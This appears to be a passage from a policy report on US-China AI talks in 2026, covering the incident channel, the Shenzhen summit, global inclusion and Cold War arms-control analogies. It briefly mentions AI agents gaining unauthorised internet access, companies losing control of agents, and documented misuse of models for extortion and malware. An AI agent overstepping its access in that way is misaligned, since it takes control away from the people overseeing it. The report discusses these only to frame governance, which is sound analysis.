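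After the Washington summit, the White House said the United States and China would create a communication channel for AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the Chinese account of the leaders' conversation, Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

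The two governments agree on the main points and differ more in emphasis and vocabulary. Both said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term, according to Reuters. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Someone who read only the American text might therefore think Xi had accepted more than he had.

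In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

### What the incident channel would have to settle

People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A hotline between leaders works as long as someone answers it, but an AI incident may begin inside a private company that would prefer not to disclose it. VOA, the US international broadcaster, asked several specialists what the channel might cover.

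Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and hire technical staff who could judge whether an incident had crossed it. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be one likely trigger.

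Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An accident like the Medicare breach, if it happened in China, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but each government would learn more about the other's companies and their weaknesses. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived bad times would depend on how well it protected such information.

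Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction matters because a government has good reason to warn a rival when one of its own companies loses control of an agent, but no reason to warn it about an attack the government ordered. Sisson also wanted both leaders to hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

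By mid-November the two governments had publicly settled little of this. They did not say in their statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other. That is weaker than the channel both governments had announced in September and suggests the channel did not yet exist.

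Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expected the dialogue to help each government understand the risks.

### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

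Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent and Trump have each made a claim about what the two leaders agreed on AI, and the Chinese account supports each claim only in part.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he spoke of not launching any major military operation without a human.

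A requirement that a human take part in every military decision might cover each drone's choice of each target. The narrower version would allow software to choose all the targets in an operation that a general had ordered. Bessent did not say what counts as "major", or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is "involved".

The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. Global Times, citing the Xinhua news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentioned no agreement about military decisions. Xi had already spoken of human control in September, as Stan reported, so his words in Shenzhen are not evidence of a new promise.

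Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, and his claim is compatible with Xi's public remarks. But no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. For now it is best to treat Bessent's claim as one government's report of a conversation.

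Clear limits on which decisions belong to people would matter most in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Without such limits, he warned, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would still be involved in the decision but would have little time to disagree with the recommendation.

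The other claim, about "minimum guardrails", goes back to an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting. He said that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis, according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. The "joint guardrails" he announced at the White House a day later therefore rest on a conversation that, by his own account, did not define them.

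Trump had changed his position since September, when he did not want any new guardrails. But he was still rejecting "globalist" regulation at APEC that same day. The two positions are compatible if he means to accept a private understanding with Xi but reject rules written by a larger group. The other countries at APEC would then have no say in the guardrails, even though the results would affect their people.

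China's summary of the meeting also did not mention export controls or the wider rivalry in technology, The Straits Times reported, although Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the new American limits on renting chips abroad. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the omission was unsurprising, because Beijing wanted to emphasise the general direction of relations. The omission may have helped the meeting go smoothly. But chip controls are one of the main ways in which each side's AI policy affects the other, and there is no public evidence that the leaders discussed them together with safety.

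### The exchange promised for November

In September the White House promised that the AI dialogue would meet again by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, so the White House could say that it had kept its promise. But they had an hour and also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran. That was not the technical exchange that Bessent described. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by 4 December, so unless officials met without saying so, the exchange did not take place on time.

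A delay of a few weeks would matter little by itself. The specialists who spoke to VOA before the summit already had modest hopes for it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without a president's involvement. There is little sign of such institutions for AI so far. The September talks took place alongside trade negotiations, and most of what is publicly known about Shenzhen comes from television interviews.

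### The declaration with Russia

Also on 19 November, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, so the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met together. Their short *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) has four points, on UN reform, refined fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war, which the leaders reaffirmed "cannot be won and must never be fought".

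The declaration does not mention AI, which is a missed opportunity. Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia could have joined them without giving up much, although it had opposed similar language before.

The declaration also falls short of arms control. The three governments promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no date and announced no negotiations on limits. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would be forced to comply with it.

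## Whether including every state reduces misuse and accidents

No other government was present when Trump and Xi talked about guardrails in Shenzhen. How much that matters depends on where the danger comes from. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A serious accident in training a frontier model would therefore probably happen in one of those two countries. But misuse takes much less computing power, because anyone can run an open-weight model, and the victims of an accident or an attack may live anywhere.

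### What inclusion could add

People can avoid a rule by moving to a country that doesn't have it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that no single country can effectively regulate AI, although none can escape its effects. Chinese institutions did most of the writing, and the report also attacks export controls, so it suits Beijing. Its point about regulation is still fair, since Chinese companies get around export controls by renting chips in Malaysia.

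The argument for including every state applies to some dangers more than others. A frontier laboratory can't easily move to a country with weak laws, because it needs a huge number of chips and the electricity to run them. Countries other than the United States and China together have about a tenth of the computing power in those 500 supercomputers. But a gang that uses AI to write fraudulent messages needs only a few rented machines, so a single lenient country may be enough for it to operate.

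Including more countries could also speed up warnings. If every country had named one office to receive them, OpenAI's e-mail about the Medicare breach might not have taken nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. But a list of offices wouldn't have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. That would probably require a law in the company's own country.

Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Tanner and colleagues note that even New York and California have had to coordinate their definitions. According to the World Internet Conference, a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so some of that rise may come from increased press coverage.

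Then there is testing. A government with no AI specialists can't tell whether a model that its hospitals have downloaded still has its safeguards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, adopted a standard for benchmarking AI models in March 2025. Its supporters are now turning the standard into a testing system for the whole world, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

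A state-backed Chinese academy leads that work, which may make Washington distrust the results. Whoever writes a test strongly influences which models count as safe. But China has this influence partly because others have neglected these meetings. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complained in Geneva that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

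Finally, governments that feel shut out may look for AI elsewhere. Speakers at a July 2026 discussion said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains, wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

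Few excluded countries have enough computing power to build their own frontier systems, although advocates of inclusion sometimes warn that they will build unsafe ones. These countries are more likely to adapt an open-weight model, possibly without adding any safeguards. Access to well-protected models would give them less reason to do this, but only if they trusted the supplier not to cut them off in a dispute.

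### What it costs

In July 2026 someone asked Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over the rules for AI. She replied that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Both had reason to overstate what the UN can do, so their pessimism is fairly good evidence that such an agreement is unlikely.

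AI will keep advancing while states negotiate. The UN panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. The first and second sessions of the Global Dialogue are ten months apart, so at that rate the tasks would grow about three- to sixfold between them.

A text that everyone can accept may contain very little. The UN's universal membership gives its process legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than what every member already accepts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Geneva session bears this out. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its co-chairs saw countries converging on AI's promise for development, on unequal access, on human rights and the protection of children, and on the need to cooperate.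 None of these points is specifically about losing control of AI or using it to build weapons.

Secretary-General Guterres asked for more in Geneva, calling for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript. In its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global South Alliance (2026) had also wanted the session to define "AI red lines", meaning uses that nobody should accept.

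Larger talks make secrets harder to keep. The results of a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may be useful to that person. If each government independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking such a result, the chance of a leak would be about 2 per cent with two governments and about 86 per cent with 193. Governments could reduce this risk by warning every country but showing only a few the details, though the rest would have to trust the warning without seeing the evidence.

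Even two governments may use safety talks to spy on each other. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, defended the talks with China partly because they show Washington where Chinese AI is strong and weak. She asked how the United States could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read her remarks too, which gives them a reason to share less in the talks.

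### Different priorities

According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in written submissions before the Geneva session, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries get the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI.

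Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said in an interview carried by allAfrica that developing countries worry AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up. In a country with no AI industry, a health minister who can't afford AI software has more immediate worries than a rogue superintelligence.

The ranking is limited evidence because respondents chose to send submissions, and a government that ranks safety second may still care about it a lot. Respondents may also have meant different things by "safety", such as protecting children or preventing loss of control. Still, the result suggests that inviting every government would shift the conversation towards access, and the co-chairs' list of shared concerns is consistent with that.

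Some groups want richer countries to carry more of the burden. The Global Digital Justice Forum, in its submission to the United Nations, asked governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from climate negotiations and means that every country has duties, but those that did more to cause the problem have larger ones. This makes some sense for AI accidents, since most of the risk now comes from two countries. It would be harder to apply to misuse, where a poor country with lax policing may be the weak point.

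### How far capability has spread

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to concentrate on the leading states. Suppose two leading states each have a 5 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, and fifty other states each have a 0.1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.95² × 0.999⁵⁰, or 14.2 per cent.

Halving the risk in the two leading states lowers the total to 9.6 per cent, while halving it in all fifty others lowers the total only to 12.0 per cent and requires action by fifty governments instead of two. A diplomat with limited time should therefore start with the two leading states.

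If capability spreads and each of the other fifty states has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk rises to 29.8 per cent. Halving the leaders' risk now lowers the total to 26.0 per cent, while halving the others' risk lowers it to 20.4 per cent. The table also includes a weaker agreement in which all 52 states cut their risk by a fifth.

| Yearly chance of at least one disaster | Others at 0.1% each | Others at 0.5% each |
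|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| Two leaders halve their risk | 9.6% | 26.0% |
| Fifty others halve their risk | 12.0% | 20.4% |
| All 52 cut their risk by a fifth | 11.5% | 24.6% |

The value of including every state depends on how far capability has spread. In this example, a strong agreement between two countries leaves less risk than a weak one among all countries when the danger is mostly in those two (9.6 against 11.5 per cent), but the weak agreement leaves less risk once the danger has spread (24.6 against 26.0 per cent). Halving the leaders' risk and halving the others' are about equally useful when each of the fifty other countries carries a risk of 0.2 per cent, because the others' risks then add up to roughly as much as the leaders'.

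Which states stay out also matters. Suppose five of the fifty are reckless and have a 3 per cent chance each, while the remaining 45 have about 0.22 per cent each. The total is still about 30 per cent. If the 45 careful states join an agreement and halve their risk but the five reckless ones refuse, the total falls only to about 26 per cent. An agreement that includes most states can therefore leave out the few that account for most of the risk outside the leading states.

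Nobody knows the real figures, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another. Accidents in training the most capable models are closer to the first column, while hacking and fraud are closer to the second because people can already download useful models.

The example also wrongly treats the risks as independent. Most of what the fifty states can do with AI comes from models built in the two leading ones. If Washington and Beijing agreed on when a model is too dangerous to release for download, they could slow the spread of dangerous models to everybody else. A small group could therefore reduce the risk in countries outside it, though those countries might see this as an attempt to keep them dependent.

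### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best historical test of inclusion because almost every state belongs to it. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament.

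The two sides wanted different things, so they had something to trade. AI could allow a similar bargain. If most governments care first about access to AI and the leading states care about safety, those states could offer models and computing power to countries that accept safety rules.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the nuclear bargain took about 25 years to reach, from the arrival of the bomb to the treaty's entry into force in 1970. But the treaty has lasted, unlike many agreements between Washington and Moscow.

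Mauricio Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that almost all the states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have stayed without them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having them. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

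In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs while it was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The treaty explains at most part of the difference between what Kennedy feared and what happened. His figure was a warning and may have been too high. Bombs were expensive and difficult to build, and many countries that signed probably never wanted one. West Germany and Japan could have built them but had American protection, while Moscow kept its Eastern European allies from trying.

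These causes are hard to separate in South Korea's case. It started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. Washington pressed it heavily to stop, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. Washington had leverage because South Korea depended on it for defence, but the treaty gave Washington a specific commitment to demand and later gave South Korea's neighbours some assurance.

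Without strong inspections, membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not enough to stop a state from seeking nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty probably helped most where a government was undecided about building nuclear weapons and a powerful ally cared what it chose. This suggests that an AI treaty signed by 193 states would achieve little unless somebody checked compliance and had influence over the states that broke the rules.

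Countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did a lot of damage. A. Q. Khan, an engineer from Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, ran a network that sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which were members at the time. One country outside an agreement can undo some of what the members have achieved, and AI would be easier to spread this way because copying it is far easier than shipping centrifuges.

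Sharing technology carried risks too. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The computing power and training that help a country improve its hospitals could also help it build a hacking programme. Governments could share skills in testing and security before sharing the most capable models, but people who learn how to find weaknesses in software can also exploit them.

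McNamara thinks the NPT's stigma against new nuclear states is worth imitating, but he doubts that stigma alone would work for a technology that is so easy to copy. He suggests tracking the chips used to train AI models, much as governments track weapons-grade uranium. This would help with large training runs, but it would do much less about a model that someone has already released, since copying it needs no special material. The NPT also deals with what governments build, whereas many people who misuse AI don't work for a government.

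### Who misused AI in 2025 and 2026

Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that caught people misusing their models. Anthropic's disclosure about the Chinese state-sponsored group is the best-known case. A few months earlier, in August 2025, the company reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic also said that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, which brings in money for their government.

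Another 2025 case involved four countries. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that used an AI model to write its commands. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The targets were Ukrainian, the model came from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the software accessed it through the American company Hugging Face.

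In 2026 the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report both listed cyberattacks and deepfake harassment among the harms already happening, according to Tanner and colleagues. None of this shows how common misuse is. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no record with a company, so the published cases probably overstate the share of misuse that involves closed American models.

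Including every state would probably not have stopped the state-linked attacks. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration two years before Anthropic's disclosure. Russia was at war with Ukraine, and a seat at an AI summit is unlikely to have persuaded it to stop hacking Ukraine. North Korea needs the money and is used to breaking international rules.

Even so, some of the other countries involved could have helped. The country where a model is hosted can require the host to look for abuse, and the country where it was built can require better safeguards. In the Ukrainian case, those countries were the United States and China. An agreement between them might have made the attack harder, at least until the attackers switched to their own copy of the model.

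Including every state can help more against ordinary criminals, because most governments want to stop them and because victims, suspects and computers are often in different countries. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, is a broad attempt at such cooperation and includes duties to share electronic evidence. But governments differ widely on what counts as a crime, and human rights groups objected that repressive ones could use the treaty's powers to pursue dissidents.

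### Starting with two and widening later

Several proposals try to combine the speed of a small group with the reach of a large one. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under this proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans very large training runs and research that advances towards superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's governing council and could admit other powerful states later.

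Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. But they think a halt has to reach every country eventually. They roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

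A deal between two states would therefore leave about two years to bring in everyone else, compared with the 25 years the NPT took. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to attract nearly all other states. Their plan would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and would sanction states that refused to join or, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Such pressure might work against a small country but would be dangerous against a nuclear-armed one such as Russia or India.

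Their plan is fairer than the NPT in one way, because its bans would apply equally to the leading states, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their bombs. But the other countries would have little say in the rules at first, and some might see the plan as a way for two rich powers to freeze the market while they are ahead. Hatz notes that researchers on AI governance have raised this problem about clubs of advanced states more generally. Critics of the nuclear regime have long made the same complaint.

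Another proposal, the "Secure Chips Agreement" described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would deny the best AI chips to countries that don't take part. This would give outsiders a practical reason to join, and only the main suppliers would be needed to start it. Nuclear export controls also began with a small group of suppliers. After India's nuclear test in 1974, they agreed on common export rules to support the NPT, and the Soviet Union was among them.

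An agreement that relies on chip controls would stop working if China could make chips as good as American ones and sold them to countries outside the agreement. China is trying hard to make such chips, so Washington may have more to offer, and more to threaten, if it negotiates soon. Washington would also have to stop using chip controls mainly to hold China back, since Beijing is unlikely to help enforce a system designed against it.

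*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that an agreement could include every country but give the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra votes. Other countries would then have a voice from the beginning, which might make them more willing to follow rules they disliked. The leading countries would keep enough control to stop a majority from weakening the agreement. But the UN Security Council works somewhat like this, and its permanent members regularly block action against themselves and their allies.

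All three depend on the United States and China wanting the same thing. Hatz cites an argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The two countries don't yet have a comparable understanding about AI. Many participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN could achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems.

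For now, China and the United States are each gathering their own group of countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization, with no Western members and few African ones. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement favouring growth in AI. If the groups write different rules, a developer could choose the easier set, and adding more countries to each group would not prevent that.

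Washington and Beijing could sensibly start with one of the problems discussed in July, which was how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. Neither government can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the victims may be in countries that have never built one. The two governments could agree on what a warning should contain, then send warnings to every government that names a recipient. Countries outside both groups could join without taking sides or waiting for 193 states to agree on anything else.

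## What Cold War arms control did, and which of it carries over to AI

The United States and the Soviet Union tried the most ambitious kind of nuclear arms control first, in 1946, and failed. Their later agreements were much narrower. Some only helped the two governments avoid misunderstandings, and others limited particular weapons while both sides kept building the rest.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials expected the Soviet Union to build some too. Bernard Baruch, a financier who advised President Truman, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would hand over its bombs, and no country could make its own.

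The two sides disagreed about the order of these steps. Washington would keep its bombs until the authority was working, but Moscow would have to accept inspectors and give up its programme from the start. Baruch also wanted to remove the veto that would have let the Soviet Union block punishment for violations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected the plan and proposed banning and destroying the existing bombs first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

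One study that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another also cites American secrecy and domestic politics as reasons the plan failed. But Stalin was already rushing to build a bomb, using information from spies inside the Manhattan Project, so he might have rejected a fairer plan too.

The closest AI counterpart is a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, who had been President Nixon's national security adviser, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that ideas like this repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed because leading states would have had to give up sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. The 1972 US-Soviet treaty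 on missile defence, which Kissinger helped to negotiate, comes close to an exception, since each side agreed to leave most of its territory undefended.

China is behind the United States in AI, as the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Global Times' opinion piece *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* warns that talk of arms control could be a way to "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules". A freeze at today's capabilities would entrench those disparities. The United States could avoid Baruch's mistake if it also gave something up at each step, for instance by relaxing some chip controls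 as China accepts limits on training.

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters through slow diplomatic channels. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. On the last day, he had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles because that was quicker.

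In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. It carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israel attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told Moscow over the link that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

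Accidents were another worry. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but an accidental explosion could have looked like the start of an attack. In 1971 the two governments promised to guard better against accidents and to notify each other:

- at once, of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war;
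- at once, if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to war;
- in advance, of planned missile launches beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

Nobody can say how much this reduced the risk of war, because success would mean that nothing happened.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel announced in September as confidence-building measures because they do not restrain AI development and include no means of enforcement or verification.

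The 1971 agreement is a better model for the channel than the hotline, because the two sides agreed in advance what to report. They also had to report unexplained incidents without waiting to learn the cause. OpenAI waited for more facts before it told Australia about the Medicare breach, and a similar rule for AI would have removed that excuse. Even with such a rule, a government could usually send a warning only after the company involved had reported the incident.

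A hotline is also useless if one side won't answer. China seems to treat crisis links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, according to War on the Rocks, while the United States thinks they are most useful when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they propose a standing dialogue on AI incidents that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House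 of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

### Rules for ships, and perhaps for drones

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer USS Walker twice in two days. Each navy worried that a captain might mistake a dangerous manoeuvre for an attack.

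The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required American and Soviet ships to keep a safe distance when watching each other. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and both navies adopted signals to announce what they were about to do. Officers met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common, although neither navy had to give up any ships.

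The agreement was written for vessels and aircraft with people on board. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it, which would have violated the agreement if the drone had had a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" that would fill such gaps. The grant went to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that had already recommended confidence-building measures for military AI (CNAS, 2021).

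New rules could cover how close drones may come to ships and how they signal what they are about to do. A commander may take more risks with a drone because it has no crew, and a rival may be quicker to shoot it down for the same reason. That makes incidents more likely, though each may be less likely to start a war. This agreement probably needs less change than any other Cold War agreement to be useful for AI, because the navies could check each other's behaviour by watching it.

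### SALT and the missile defence treaty

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet build-up, while Soviet leaders worried most about American missile defences. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972.

Defences can speed up a race in offensive weapons, which is a reason to limit them. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected such limits, replying that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!", according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*. But suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900. It can still fire the remaining 100, enough to deter almost anyone. If the attacker has defences that can stop 90 of those, only ten get through, and a surprise attack starts to look less suicidal. That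 country will then want many more missiles to make up for the attacker's defences.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty therefore allowed each side only two missile defence sites. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), a separate five-year agreement froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The agreement also allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet launchers on submarines if the two countries scrapped older ones.

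But the agreement limited launchers, not warheads. The United States had begun to put several warheads on each missile, and each warhead could hit a separate target. It replaced 550 of its land-based missiles with a new type that carried three warheads each, which put 1,650 warheads on the same number of launchers. By common estimates, the number of warheads in American long-range nuclear forces rose from under 6,000 in 1972 to more than 9,000 in 1979, while the Soviet number rose from about 2,500 to about 5,000. The two countries' combined arsenals, including short-range weapons, later peaked at more than 60,000 warheads.

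The agreements still had some effect. Neither side built a nationwide missile defence, and the Soviet Union stopped adding launchers for land-based missiles. Without SALT the arsenals might have been even larger. But the limits shifted the race from launchers to warheads, accuracy and other things the agreements didn't restrict.

A limit on the computing power used to train AI models could do the same, because developers would work harder on improving their algorithms. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, after five years developers under a fixed limit could match models that had once required 32 times as much computing. An AI agreement would therefore need a limit that falls over time, or a committee with the power to change it.

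Most of the decline from more than 60,000 nuclear warheads worldwide to roughly 12,000 today happened after the Cold War had begun to wind down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) points out that this left the two largest arsenals without a formal monitoring system for the first time in decades. The three-power declaration from Shenzhen did not replace that system.

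### Talks among scientists

Scientists from both sides began meeting before their governments were ready to negotiate. In 1957 some met in Pugwash, a village in Canada, two years after Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others had warned world leaders about nuclear war. Participants in the Pugwash conferences discussed limits on testing and missile defence long before their governments agreed to any. They probably helped persuade Soviet officials to accept limits on missile defence, although their influence is hard to separate from the effects of cost and the official talks.

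AI has similar meetings. An unofficial group of American and Chinese experts held 11 rounds of talks over more than five years, according to Brookings (2025). They found early on that they lacked shared definitions of key AI terms, so they wrote a glossary together. Washington and Beijing still don't use the same name even for their official dialogue.

Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, proposed in September 2026 that the official talks start with misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with people who understand the technology. This advice is timely because Bessent and trade officials lead much of the present dialogue.

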